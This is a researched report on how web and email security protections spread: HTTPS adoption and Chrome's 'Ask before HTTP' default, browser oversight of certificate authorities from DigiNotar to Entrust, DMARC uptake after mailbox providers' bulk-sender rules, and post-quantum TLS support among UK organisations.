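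More surprisingly, the study found almost no link between a site's server software and its use of HTTPS, even though Let's Encrypt's installation tool worked with the most common server programs and reduced the job to a single command. Perhaps this was because site owners still had to know about the tool and decide to use it. However, the study shows only correlations at one point in time, and owners who cared about security may have chosen better hosts.

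Global pressures also had uneven effects across countries. In February 2017, Chrome users on Windows loaded 63% of pages over HTTPS in the United States, but only 36% in Japan and 29% in South Korea. Felt and colleagues couldn't say whether culture, old infrastructure or law explained the gap. By early 2025, Firefox users loaded 93.8% of pages over HTTPS in Japan and 91.2% in South Korea, but the figures for Sudan and Myanmar were still just above 50%.

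The trend could be predicted without knowing its causes. Felt and colleagues extended the growth rates of early 2017 and forecast that desktop browsing would be largely encrypted within two years. By 2019, the encrypted share of browsing in Chrome ranged from 72% to 95% across operating systems.

### Why the curve levelled off

HTTPS adoption in Chrome has a ceiling, the share at which it levels off, in large part because some pages can't easily use HTTPS. Many home routers, and many other devices on separate networks, have a settings page at the address 192.168.0.1. Nobody owns that address, so no certificate authority can verify its owner. Company intranets with short names such as "intranet" have the same problem.

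Thompson and colleagues call these private sites and find that they account for by far the largest part of Chrome's unencrypted traffic. Leaving them out raises the HTTPS share from 84% to nearly 97% on Linux, from 95% to 98% on Windows, and to more than 99% on Android and Mac. Unencrypted connections to private sites are also less risky, because an attacker has to be on the same local network to tamper with them.

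Firefox's data from early 2025 mostly agree. With local addresses removed, Kerschbaumer and colleagues' figures put HTTPS at about 96.5% on Linux and 97% on Windows, but only about 95% on Android, well below Chrome's figure. Kerschbaumer and colleagues also suggest a different reason for the flattening: more people in less developed countries came online and visited more unencrypted sites. Both explanations could be partly right, but the Linux figures show how much private sites alone can distort the total.

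Some public sites had technical reasons to stay unencrypted. For example, a manufacturer's web page for setting up a printer may need to send unencrypted requests to the printer over the local network, and browsers blocked encrypted pages from doing this. Chrome has since added a permission that allows these requests.

Many other owners had paid no attention to encryption. When Google contacted the companies responsible for the most unencrypted page loads, it found that switching wasn't especially hard for many of them. Often, the unencrypted loads came from an old address that immediately forwards visitors to an encrypted one. The forwarding happens before the "Not secure" label can appear, so neither the visitor nor the owner sees a problem. But an attacker on the network can still intercept the first request and send the visitor somewhere else.

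### Asking before every unencrypted site

Since 2022, Chrome has had a stricter setting, "Always Use Secure Connections", that tries HTTPS first and asks the user's permission before loading an unencrypted page. But few people turn on settings like this. Only about two million Firefox users have ever switched on a similar mode, and about a third of them switched it off again, according to Kerschbaumer and colleagues. Their 2025 measurements covered more than 140 million Firefox users.

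In October 2025 Google said it would make the setting the default for public sites a year later, with Chrome 154. It could do so because so many sites had already moved to HTTPS. In 2016, asking permission before every unencrypted page would have interrupted nearly half of desktop page loads, and users would have learned to click through the warnings. Each rise in adoption let Google use a stronger warning, which put more pressure on the sites that still lacked HTTPS.

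Google first tested the default on a small percentage of users. The median user saw less than one warning a week, and a user at the 95th percentile saw fewer than three. Google planned to turn the setting on in April 2026 for the more than one billion people who had chosen Chrome's enhanced protection against dangerous sites.

Chrome 154 reached desktop users from 22 September 2026 with a warning before unencrypted HTTP connections on by default, according to the Japanese software news site 窓の杜's *「Google Chrome 154」が公開、HTTP接続時に警告する「Ask before HTTP」が既定有効に* (2026). A month later, DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* that all users had it. They explain that the old label appeared only after the connection had exposed the user's data, while the new warning appears beforehand. The warning also covers unencrypted addresses that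 forward visitors elsewhere, according to Chromium's *Adapting your website for Chrome's "Ask-before-HTTP" warning*.

Once a user accepts the risk for a site, Chrome doesn't ask again unless the user doesn't visit it for at least two weeks. Early Google figures quoted in *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (Pogorelec, 2026) show that nearly 95% of desktop users see no warnings in a given week and fewer than 1% see three or more.

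These numbers suggest that users will tolerate the default, but they are counts of warnings, not of sites that switched because of the default. They look somewhat lower than the trial's numbers, possibly because sites had moved to HTTPS in the meantime, though the trial also covered a different group of users. Before the release, Google had also been asking the largest remaining sites to move, so the effect of the warning is again hard to separate from that of the outreach.

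Google says Chrome is the first browser to turn on such a warning for everyone, and hopes others will follow. Google also plans to use full-page warnings against weaknesses in certificates. From March 2027, Chrome will show them on sites whose certificates trace back to an authority using P-256, a common type of cryptographic key, according to *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026).

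## How browser makers police the companies that issue certificates

Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla each keep a list of the certificate authorities they trust, known as a root store. A browser maker can put a full-page warning in front of a single website, or in front of every website whose certificate comes from an authority it doesn't trust. Site owners get certificates so that visitors' browsers will accept their sites, so they have little reason to buy from an authority that Chrome rejects. In practice, an authority needs a place on these lists to stay in business.

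Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) requires a certificate authority to bring Chrome's users more value than risk, and Google applies the policy at its "sole discretion". Approval does not pass automatically to a new owner. An authority must normally warn Google at least 30 days before a sale, and Google can make the buyer apply again. Google is also shortening its list of trusted root certificates, the master certificates from which all of an authority's others descend. From September 2027, each owner may have only two. DigiCert, one of the largest authorities, set 12 November 2026 as the date to move its new website certificates onto the two roots it will keep.

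### Shared rules, audits and public confessions

Most of the rules come from the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of certificate authorities and makers of software that relies on certificates. Its Baseline Requirements include how an authority must check that an applicant controls a domain and how quickly it must cancel a faulty certificate. A new rule needs two-thirds of the votes cast by authorities and more than half of those cast by software makers, so either group can block it. But browser makers can also write stricter rules into their own policies, as Google does in places, so they can still impose a rule that the authorities blocked in the Forum.

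An outside auditor must examine each authority at least once a year, with no gaps between the periods covered. Between audits, authorities must report their own failures in public, however minor. In August 2026 Let's Encrypt reported itself on Mozilla Bugzilla (2026), a public bug tracker, because its policy document lacked a newly required sentence promising to follow Google's policy. Let's Encrypt's compliance software had flagged a similar report from Google's own certificate authority. Public reports can thus help other authorities find the same mistake.

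In a 2024 presentation to the Forum, *Chrome Browser Update*, Google's Chrome team said that it relied on these reports to demonstrate "that continued trust is justified" and wanted them to be boring. Reviewers can be strict about the answers. When the Greek authority HARICA reported a lapse in 2026, a reviewer on Mozilla Bugzilla warned that promises of more training or human review would not count as a response. The reviewer wanted to know which automatic controls existed before the lapse and why they had missed it.

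### What DigiNotar's audit missed

In November 2010 PricewaterhouseCoopers (2010) certified that DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, met European standards for issuing certificates. The approval was due to last three years, subject to yearly checks. An intruder got into DigiNotar's public web servers on 17 June 2011 and issued the first of at least 531 rogue certificates on 10 July.

Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated the breach, reported that DigiNotar's web servers ran outdated software and that the servers it examined had no antivirus protection (Prins, 2011, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach*). DigiNotar kept the machines that issued certificates in a physically secure room, but they all belonged to one Windows network domain, so a single weak password gave access to all of them.

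DigiNotar's staff discovered rogue certificates on 19 July, after repairing a routine test that had stopped working. They cancelled the ones they could find but did not tell Mozilla. One they missed was valid for Google's sites, and an attacker used it to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) traces the public discovery to a Gmail user who posted on a help forum on 28 August about a warning from Chrome. Chrome had an extra check for certificates on Google's own sites but not on other sites.

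Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) gives three reasons for removing DigiNotar completely from its list of trusted authorities: the company had failed to notify Mozilla, nobody knew how many rogue certificates existed, and attackers were already using them. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September. Comodo, another authority, had also issued rogue certificates that year, apparently to the same intruder. It stayed on the list, having told Mozilla immediately. One reader of Mozilla's post defended the different treatment, arguing that removing Comodo would have taught other authorities never to admit a mistake.

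The audit took place more than seven months before the break-in, so some of the faults may have appeared later. Schultze (2011) started a discussion on a Mozilla mailing list, *DigiNotar EV and Auditor Accountability*, in which Jean-Marc Desperrier listed other possible explanations. The standards might have allowed such faults, DigiNotar might have hidden them, or the auditors might have done poor work. Outsiders could not tell from a one-page audit certificate which explanation was true. Schultze suggested requiring authorities to disclose more of the audit, and Lucas Adamski proposed suspending auditors whose clients were later compromised.

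Mozilla is only now introducing a rule close to what Schultze suggested. Its *Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI* (2026) acknowledges that ordinary audit reports give "only limited visibility" into an authority's controls and how the auditor tested them. For audit periods starting from July 2027, authorities must obtain a report that describes each control, how it was tested and the result. Mozilla generally expects to read these reports only when it has a reason to, such as an incident, so they may be more useful for explaining failures than for preventing them.

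### A public record of every certificate

Fox-IT could not identify every certificate the intruder had issued, because most of DigiNotar's logs were on the compromised servers and someone had tampered with the logs. Certificate Transparency keeps a record that an intruder at the authority can't erase. The authority submits each certificate to public logs that accept new entries but never delete old ones. A log returns a signed timestamp, which the authority usually embeds in the certificate. Chrome rejects certificates that lack the required timestamps. Anyone can search the logs, so a bank can look for certificates it never requested.

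In the DigiNotar attack, the intruder created the Google certificate on 10 July, and heavy use of it began on 4 August. Under today's rules, Chrome would have rejected the certificate if it had not been logged. If it had been logged, Google would have had 25 days to spot it before the main attack. But someone has to monitor the logs, and audits are still needed to catch problems that logs can't show, such as an authority's weak password.

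Google introduced the requirement in stages. According to Google's *Certificate Transparency*, from January 2015 Chrome applied it to "extended validation" certificates, for which authorities also check the organisation's identity. Chrome removed this special status from unlogged certificates but showed visitors no warning. From June 2016 Chrome rejected unlogged new certificates from Symantec, then one of the largest authorities. In October 2016 the Chrome team announced that it wanted the same rule for all authorities. Sleevi (2017), in *Certificate Transparency in Chrome*, revised the timetable to give other browsers more support. The rule then covered every certificate issued after 30 April 2018.

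DigiCert began logging all its new certificates by default that February, ahead of the deadline. Using data from 2015 to 2018, Stark, Sleevi and colleagues found in *Does Certificate Transparency Break the Web?* that 71% of HTTPS requests already supported logging. Google later reported that virtually all publicly trusted authorities logged their certificates by default. Certificates issued before the deadline have since expired, so logging is now close to universal among the public websites that Chrome users can reach without a warning.

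Logging spread much faster than HTTPS had, mainly because Google had to get only a few dozen authorities to adopt it, and site owners generally had to do nothing. Authorities also could not just claim to log their certificates. Chrome checks for the timestamps when it connects to a site, so customers of an authority that didn't log would soon complain.

### Removing a large authority without breaking its customers' sites

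Removing DigiNotar cut off innocent customers overnight. Removing a much larger authority would have broken so many websites that the authority might reasonably have doubted browser makers would do it. Symantec had about 30% of the market, according to Terms.Law's *Google Will Reject Symantec's SSL Certificates* (2017).

In January 2017 a post on a public Mozilla forum drew attention to questionable Symantec certificates. Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) reports that an investigation found Symantec had let several other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight, and had known for some time that those organisations' security was deficient. Google put the number of improperly issued certificates at 30,000, while Symantec admitted to 127. The logs probably helped expose the problem, since Symantec had by then been required to log its new certificates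 for seven months, but Google's account does not mention them.

Chrome withdrew trust in Symantec's certificates in three steps, which Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* lists by release. Chrome 65 rejected anything that Symantec's old systems issued after 1 December 2017. In April 2018, Chrome 66 rejected certificates issued before June 2016, when compulsory logging began for Symantec. Chrome 70 rejected the rest that October. Google had first proposed rejecting the pre-June 2016 certificates in August 2017, but moved the date to give site owners more time. Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert for $950 million and a stake of about 30%. Customers could get replacements from DigiCert or any other trusted authority.

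Unlike Symantec's customers, Entrust's did not have to replace their certificates early. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (June 2024) cited six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve by Entrust. Chrome would reject Entrust certificates issued after 11 November 2024 but accept older ones until they expired. Certificates could last at most 398 days, so the last of these could run until mid-December 2025. The block did not apply on iPhones, where Apple's policies prevent Chrome from using Google's list of trusted issuers.

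Blocking certificates by date depends on Certificate Transparency. An authority writes the start date on its own certificates and could backdate them, so Chrome uses the timestamp from the Certificate Transparency log instead. In 2011, a reader of Mozilla's DigiNotar post suggested blocking certificates by date. Another reader asked whether an attacker could forge the dates, and Daniel Veditz of Mozilla replied that an attacker with the right kind of certificate could.

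Entrust's *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement* (2024) blamed a misinterpretation of the Forum's requirements and described some of the resulting errors as "non-security related". Even if that is right, it does not answer Google's main complaint that Entrust repeatedly failed to do what it had promised after each incident. Hours before Google's decision, Ristić (2024), in *Entrust in Trouble*, had already described problems going back to 2020 and trouble with Mozilla and other browser makers.

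Browser makers can credibly threaten removal because it does them little harm and the authority's customers can get equivalent certificates from a competitor. Visitors to a site that leaves Entrust won't notice the change. Google has since used the same method on two smaller authorities, Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, rejecting certificates issued after July 2025, according to Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025). Some authorities no longer resist. In 2026 the Spanish authority Firmaprofesional reported on Mozilla Bugzilla that it had broken one of Chrome's rules and would accept the loss of Chrome's trust from the end of September instead of seeking an exemption.

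### The vote for 47-day certificates

The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) argues for shorter certificate lifetimes partly because a domain may change hands while its certificate is still valid, and the previous owner could then impersonate the new one. It also argues that cancelling certificates is unreliable, because authorities don't always cancel in time and a browser may not find out when they do, whereas certificates expire without anyone having to act.

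Authorities had twice voted such proposals down.

| Ballot on shorter lifetimes | Authorities in favour | Against | Abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2017 | 1 | 24 | 3 | Failed |
| September 2019 | 11 | 20 | 2 | Failed |
| April 2025 | 25 | 0 | 5 | Passed |

CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot 185* (2017) proposed a shorter maximum lifetime for certificates. Let's Encrypt was the only certificate authority to vote for it, and the browser makers split two against two. A month later the forum passed a milder proposal, *Ballot 193* (2017), which cut the maximum from 39 months to 825 days. After the forum rejected *Ballot SC022v2* (2019), Apple acted alone. It announced in 2020 that its software would reject new certificates valid for more than 398 days, and that became the limit for everyone.

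Apple also proposed the 2025 ballot, and all four browser makers that voted supported it. No authority voted against it, partly because the group of voters had changed. Of the twenty authorities that voted against the 2019 ballot, at least six voted for this one and three abstained, while most of the others don't appear in the count. The proposal had also changed. Davidson (2025), writing for DigiCert in *TLS Certificate Lifetimes Will Officially Reduce to 47 Days*, recalls a long, contested debate and several drafts that incorporated comments from authorities and their customers. After 2020, authorities also knew that voting against a limit might not prevent it.

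The maximum certificate lifetime fell to 200 days on 15 March 2026 and will fall to 100 days on 15 March 2027 and 47 days on 15 March 2029, according to Richard Hicks' *47 Day Certificates* (2026). A site will then need about eight certificates a year, which is hard to manage by hand. From March 2027, Google will require every certificate authority on Chrome's list to offer automatic issuance and renewal.

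### Who judges the browser makers

Ken Dawber, commenting on Mozilla's post about DigiNotar, objected that Mozilla was acting as "judge, jury and executioner". Dawber wanted outside parties to decide such cases, and a competent authority to run DigiNotar in the meantime to protect innocent customers. Veditz replied that DigiNotar had no right to a place in Mozilla's products, and that users who disagreed could choose another browser. A new operator would not have removed the rogue certificates already in circulation.

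Veditz's point about choice is weaker for Chrome, because Chrome has a large share of web traffic. Google also runs a certificate authority, so it polices its own competitors, and no outside body hears appeals. In practice, publicity limits Google, because the company has to give its reasons where rivals and customers can check them against incident reports and logs. In Symantec's case, Google changed its dates after a public debate. The Symantec plan resembled Dawber's proposal, in that another company took over issuing certificates while customers moved.

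Giving the decision to a government would not guarantee a better one. Mozilla at first exempted DigiNotar's certificates for Dutch government services because the government's computer emergency team believed the intruder hadn't reached them. Within days the government audited DigiNotar and withdrew that assessment, and Mozilla ended the exemption.

Only certificate authorities and software makers vote in the CA/Browser Forum. Site owners have no vote, although they will have to automate renewals or do the extra ones by hand when certificates last at most 47 days.

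## DMARC: why most domains stopped at the minimum that mailbox providers required

Large mailbox providers can refuse a sender's mail, much as browser makers can refuse a certificate authority's certificates. Google and Yahoo began using that power in February 2024 to make bulk senders publish DMARC records, and Microsoft followed in May 2025. But all three accept a record set to p=none, with which a domain owner asks receivers to do nothing about forged mail. Most domains with a DMARC record still don't enforce it fully.

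### One forged invoice under three policies

Suppose a criminal sends the homeowner a forged invoice from the plumber's address. The message passes SPF and DKIM only for the criminal's own domain, which doesn't match the domain in the "From" line, so it fails DMARC. The homeowner's mail provider then looks up how the plumber wants failed messages handled.

Under p=none, the plumber asks for no action. A spam filter may still catch the invoice, but otherwise it lands in the inbox. If the plumber's record includes an address for reports, the provider may later send a summary showing that an unknown server used the firm's name. Under p=quarantine, the invoice goes to the spam folder, where the homeowner could still find it. Under p=reject, the provider refuses the message, so the homeowner never sees it.

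Other settings can weaken a strict policy. Länge, Ballreich and colleagues point out in *From Matrix to Metrics* that if the owner sets a separate policy of "none" for subdomains, the criminal can write from an invented subdomain, such as "billing" in front of the plumber's domain. An owner can also apply the policy to only a percentage of failing messages. If the plumber quarantines 50% of them, the criminal can send more invoices to make up for those quarantined.

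Mailbox providers differ in how strictly they follow a domain's DMARC policy. Yahoo's *FAQs* say it rejects any message that fails DMARC if the domain uses p=reject. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* describes a DMARC failure as one of several factors, although Gmail generally follows the domain owner's policy. *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* reports older tests of 35 popular mail services, in which forged messages reached inboxes at 33 under some conditions. When the forger imitated an existing contact or another user of the same service, 25 of the services displayed that person's photo, name card or past emails alongside the forgery.

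### From 1% to about half of popular domains

DMARC was rare until the late 2010s. *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* reports that 1.1% of the top million domains had DMARC in 2015 and 4.6% had it in October 2017. Länge and colleagues found DMARC records on 55.6% of the 100,000 most popular domains in April 2025 and 58.4% in December.

One of three more recent counts, by Berezin, uses data from OpenINTEL, a measurement project run by the University of Twente and two Dutch partners. The other two come from vendors with an interest in the result. EasyDMARC (2026) sells DMARC software, and *What 99,300 Domains Reveal About Email Authentication and DNS Resilience* is by Chenard, who runs the email security company Palisade.

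| Date | Domains counted | Publish a record | Enforce it, as a share of all domains counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Top million | 1.1% | Not given | *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* |
| October 2017 | Top million | 4.6% | 1% | *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* |
| April 2025 | Top 100,000 | 55.6% | 26% | Länge and colleagues |
| March 2026 | 1.8 million popular domains | 52.1% | 23% | EasyDMARC (vendor) |
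| July 2026 | Top million | 45.8% | 21.5% | Berezin |
| August 2026 | 99,300 of the top 100,000 | 58.1% | 37% | Chenard (vendor) |

These figures don't form a single curve. DMARC is more common among popular domains, which raises the figures for the top 100,000. EasyDMARC's list is longer than Berezin's but shows higher adoption, so the two must differ in which domains they include or how they count records.

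The definitions of enforcement differ too. Berezin counts only domains that apply quarantine or rejection to all failing messages, and Länge and colleagues also require protection for subdomains. Chenard mentions neither condition, so a looser definition may explain part of the higher figure. But differences in method could not account for a rise from about 1% to about half.

### What Google, Yahoo and Microsoft required

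Google had required some form of authentication for all mail to Gmail since 2022. Kumaran (2023), in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*, announced further rules for anyone sending more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses. From February 2024, these bulk senders needed SPF, DKIM and a DMARC record, and the domain in the "From" line had to match the SPF or DKIM domain. They also had to keep spam complaints below 0.3% and let people unsubscribe from marketing mail with one click.

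Yahoo began enforcing similar rules the same month but did not specify how many messages make someone a bulk sender. Google phased in its rules, and an earlier version of its FAQ gave June 2024 as the earliest date for enforcing the DMARC requirement.

In April 2025, *Strengthening Email Ecosystem* (Puneeth, 2025) announced Microsoft's rules for domains sending more than 5,000 messages a day to its consumer services, including Outlook.com and Hotmail. The rules took effect on 5 May. Microsoft first planned to put non-compliant mail in the junk folder, but then decided to reject it. The change would "remove any confusion" about why messages had gone to junk, according to a statement quoted in Windows Report's *Microsoft brings strict rules for bulk sending of Outlook emails*. However, Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines* still describes the junk folder as the first step.

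In November 2025, Google started rejecting more non-compliant mail, temporarily or permanently. The requirements did not change (Spam Resource, *Google warns*, 2025). The DMARC record is one of the more weakly enforced requirements. Google lists permanent rejection codes for bulk mail that fails SPF or DKIM, but none for a missing DMARC record. Google may slow down mail from a sender without a record and deny that sender help with delivery problems.

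The rules also apply only to mail sent to personal accounts. Google's first version covered its business service, Google Workspace, but Google later dropped it, according to GMass, which sells email marketing software. The rules therefore don't cover mail sent to the many companies that use Workspace for email.

Google's figures suggest that its requirements greatly reduced unauthenticated mail. Kumaran reported that Gmail users received 75% fewer unauthenticated messages after the 2022 rule. According to *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*, by the vendor Valimail, Google told Forbes that such messages fell by 65% after the 2024 rules, with 265 billion fewer sent that year. Valimail also relays Google's figure that 50% more bulk senders had started following best practice. If the 65% and the 265 billion describe the same change, about 140 billion unauthenticated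 messages still arrived.

These figures count unauthenticated messages, not forged ones. Some of the decline probably came from real newsletters whose senders set up authentication, and the count leaves out criminals who authenticate mail from look-alike domains. Wen (2024), in *Email scams surge over the holiday*, reported that Gmail users saw 35% fewer scams early in the 2024 holiday season than a year before, but mainly credited new AI filters for the drop.

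The first round of rules got more domains to publish records. Berezin sees a jump in adoption after the Google and Yahoo requirements, and Valimail counted 2.5 million domains that newly published authentication or DMARC records in the first sixty days of 2024. The later rules seem to have added little. Microsoft's deadline and Gmail's tougher enforcement both fell within the eight months that Länge and colleagues studied, yet adoption rose in a straight line. Most senders big enough for Microsoft's rule to cover had probably already published a record for Google and Yahoo.

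### Records that ask for nothing

In Berezin's snapshot of 18 July 2026, 458,467 of the top million domains published a DMARC record, and 46.9% of those enforced it. That is about 215,000 domains, or 21.5% of the million.

The most common record contains only a version label and p=none. Exactly the same text appears on 58,064 domains, and another 32,682 leave out only the final semicolon. Together, these two versions make up a fifth of all records. Neither gives an address for reports, so the domains' owners won't learn if someone forges their mail. The current DMARC standard defines p=none as offering "no expression of preference", according to DNSAI's *From p=none to p=reject*.

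The enforced share of records fell by 0.44 percentage points in the thirty days before the snapshot. If the number of enforcing domains stayed the same, about 4,300 new p=none records would have been enough to cause the fall, so it doesn't necessarily mean that owners relaxed their policies. Changes in the list of popular domains could also have contributed.

Enforcement has grown over longer periods. In 2017, only about 22% of valid records had a quarantine or reject policy. *The Evolution of DNS based Email Authentication* (Tatang, Zettl and Holz, 2021) still found almost 75% of records at p=none. The enforced share of records has roughly doubled since then. Among the top 100,000 domains, the share that rejected all forgeries and collected reports rose from 13.1% to 14.8% between April and December 2025.

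After the 2024 rules, still far more domains published DMARC than enforced it. Berezin's claim that the rules "demonstrably did not" move DMARC from publication to enforcement goes too far, because showing that would require a comparable count from just before the rules.

### Why the minimum was p=none

Google's *Email sender guidelines* tells bulk senders that their DMARC policy "can be set to none". Microsoft's *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com*, a help page for senders whose mail it has rejected, gives a p=none record as its example. Yahoo still asked only for p=none in July 2026, according to the vendor Palisade. All three providers recommend but do not require collecting reports. The US government, by contrast, ordered its civilian agencies to move to p=reject.

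New adopters often do only what the providers require. Of the 4,069 domains that Länge and colleagues saw publish a valid record after starting without one, 31.4% began with neither enforcement nor an address for reports. Such a record's only advantage is that it may satisfy the mailbox providers. A similar share began without enforcement but with an address for reports, and about 37% began with some form of enforcement.

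The providers' rules can't be the only reason most domains stopped at p=none, since that was already the usual policy in 2017 and 2021. The rules gave domain owners a new reason to publish a record but no reason to tighten it, and most of the benefit of tightening still went to other people.

Requiring a strict DMARC policy would also have been risky for the providers, because their own users would have lost wanted mail from senders without one. And providers get much of what they need without enforcement. Once bulk mail reliably shows which domain sent it, they can filter it based on that domain's past behaviour, whatever its DMARC policy. This may help explain why Google penalises failed SPF and DKIM checks more heavily than a missing DMARC record.

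Yahoo does offer one reward for enforcement. It displays a company's logo next to its bulk mail only if the domain's DMARC policy is quarantine or reject and the sender has a good enough reputation. This is bundling, one of the ways Ozment and Schechter propose to get past a tipping point, but the logo will appeal mostly to companies with a recognisable brand.

### The case for starting there

A cautious domain owner has good reason to start with p=none. Länge and colleagues recommend it as a first step, as long as the owner also asks for reports. The reports show which servers send mail for the domain and whether that mail passes DMARC. The owner can then find, for example, forgotten accounting software before p=reject blocks the invoices it sends.

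Mailing lists are harder to fix, because the domain owner doesn't control them. When someone writes to a list, the list's server sends a copy to every member. The server isn't in the author's SPF record, and if it adds a footer or changes the subject line, it also breaks the DKIM signature. If the author's domain uses p=reject, some members may never receive the message, even though it's genuine.

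*Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Levine and Herr, 2026), the current standard, replaced the 2015 version in May 2026. It advises general-purpose mail domains not to use p=reject and forbids receivers to reject a message on the basis of that policy alone, according to The Rejected Folder's *RFC 9989, 9990, 9991 (May 2026) explained*. The email company EmailLabs says the standard doesn't fix the underlying problem with mailing lists and forwarding.

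Whether p=reject is the right goal therefore depends on the domain. It suits a domain that only sends invoices or receipts better than a university domain whose staff write to dozens of mailing lists. Yahoo uses p=reject for its own users' addresses even though it acknowledges that this interferes with some legitimate uses. Counting every domain short of p=reject as a failure would overstate the problem. A p=none record that doesn't request reports is harder to defend, because the domain's owner gets none of the information that would justify waiting.

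### Why so few owners move on

In April 2025, 19,625 of the top 100,000 domains had a report address but a policy that left the domain or its subdomains unprotected. By December, about 11% of them had strengthened their policies: 968 had moved to full rejection and 1,257 to a policy that at least quarantines forgeries. At that rate, it would take almost four years for half of the domains to move. Nearly nine in ten of the 100,000 domains didn't change category.

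Many domain owners can't tell whether a stricter policy would be safe because they haven't given an address for receiving reports. Chenard found no report address in 20.7% of records, close to the 21.8% that Länge and colleagues had measured a year earlier. Reports also take work to use. When Kamath, who runs mail servers for family, complained about this, Berezin recommended a free program that makes the reports easier to use and takes about an evening to set up. Berezin also suggested quarantining only 25% of failing messages at first. But according to Länge and colleagues, a draft of the new standard removed the percentage setting, which partly rules out this gradual approach.

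Some owners may have tried enforcement and given up. Länge and colleagues recorded 344 domains that went from no record to quarantine or rejection and back, and suspect that too much legitimate mail had failed the checks. But the study counts failed DNS lookups as "no record", so some of these domains may never have changed their policy.

Others make mistakes that leave them with less protection than they intended. Of 625 invalid records in the same study, 202 had a faulty report address, most often because the owner had left out the "mailto:" prefix. Some owners misspelled the policy, writing "quarantinei" or "rnone". A free online checker would catch many of these errors.

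Even a correctly enforced DMARC policy can protect little if the domain's SPF record authorizes too many addresses. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (Czybik, Horlboge and Rieck, 2025) examined 12 million domains and found that 34.7% let more than 100,000 internet addresses send mail in their name. A forger who gains access to any one of those addresses can pass SPF, and therefore DMARC, for that domain. The researchers contacted 111,951 operators about problems in their records, but only 3.3% of the entries had been fixed two weeks later. Notifying owners therefore seems to achieve little unless they also have a reason to act.

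### Large firms and everyone else

The best figures on DMARC use by company size come from a vendor, EasyDMARC. It reports that 95% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, have a DMARC record and more than 80% enforce it. In the Inc. 5000, a list of fast-growing private American companies, just over half are still at the monitoring stage.

EasyDMARC attributes the difference to better security teams and a stronger wish to protect a brand. This fits the idea of a shared protection, since some companies get more of the benefit of enforcement than others. A bank whose customers receive forged mail every day will hear their complaints and may have to compensate them, so it has more to gain than a plumbing business. Smaller companies may also lack the staff to find every service that sends mail for them.

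Chenard compares domains by the company that handles their incoming mail, after adjusting for the domains' popularity. Among domains using Microsoft 365, 89.4% published a DMARC record, and 68.3% of those enforced it. For Google Workspace, the figures were 80.6% and 62.1%. Domains behind specialist security filters had the highest rates, at 94.7% and 76.0%. Chenard warns against concluding that the provider caused the difference. A company that pays for an extra filter probably cares more about security to begin with.

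Many smaller senders may not have noticed the rules. In a survey by Mailgun, an email delivery vendor, 36.9% of senders didn't know about the 2024 requirements. Mailgun says many low-volume senders had little to change.

### What the rules cost small mail operators

The bulk-sender rules exempt small operators, but the exemption is easy to lose. Google counts mail from all of a domain's subdomains together, and anyone who sends about 5,000 messages to personal Gmail accounts within a day, even once, becomes a bulk sender permanently. A charity could reach that number with a single Christmas appeal.

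Yahoo also counts forged messages towards bulk status, so a small firm could become a bulk sender because criminals sent mail in its name. Yahoo says a domain with a forgery problem should be enforcing DMARC anyway. Its rule could give these firms more reason to go beyond p=none.

Senders who follow the rules can still have their mail blocked. One person commenting on Microsoft's *Strengthening Email Ecosystem* reported that Outlook.com was blocking business-critical mail even though it passed SPF, DKIM and DMARC. Another commenter suggested a possible domain mismatch, but a DMARC pass should already rule that out. In a notice still online in March 2026, Microsoft acknowledged a problem that might cause it to temporarily reject more mail from certain IP addresses.

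Large senders can hire specialists to resolve such problems, while a volunteer has to use the same forms as everyone else. Kamath also found that Hotmail had apparently put the family's servers on a block list. Berezin replied that this was almost certainly Microsoft's internal list, and that removal requests sometimes get no answer or only a standard reply.

These individual complaints don't show how much legitimate mail small operators lose. The bulk-sender rules also can't be the main reason fewer domains run their own mail servers, since the decline began years before 2024. But Berezin argues that the decline makes life harder for the operators who remain, because they have to get their mail accepted in a system tuned for Google and Microsoft.

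## Protections switched on by hosts and protections left to each owner

Enforcing DMARC is slow partly because only a domain's owner can find out which services legitimately send its mail. Many other protections don't require this knowledge, so the company that runs an owner's website, mailboxes or DNS records can switch them on for every customer at once. A provider default is a protection that customers get this way, without doing anything.

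### Post-quantum encryption at 4,665 UK organisations

A large enough quantum computer could break the methods that browsers and servers have long used to agree on an encryption key. Attackers can record traffic now and decrypt it once they have such a machine. Newer software therefore combines an older method with one designed to resist quantum computers. The protection works only if both the browser and the server support it.

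Loizou and Ghadafi (2026), in *Measuring Post-Quantum TLS Deployment Across UK Internet Sectors*, tested organisations in ten sectors on 30 June 2026. They checked whether each organisation's website and first-choice mail server would accept a post-quantum method. Of the 4,063 websites they could reach, 44.0% did, compared with only 6.4% of the 3,858 mail services.

The gap also appears within the same organisations. Of the 3,510 that the researchers could reach over both web and mail, 1,419 had support only on the web, 84 only for mail and 144 on both. Support was about seven times as common on the web, at 45% against 6%. The paper describes it as about 16.9 times more likely there, but that is an odds ratio, 1,419 divided by 84.

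The researchers then compared how well an organisation's sector and its website's host predict whether the site has support. They scored each model by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that it gives a randomly chosen website with support a higher score than a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1. Sector alone gave 0.573, barely better than guessing, while host alone gave 0.957. Using both raised the AUC only to 0.962.

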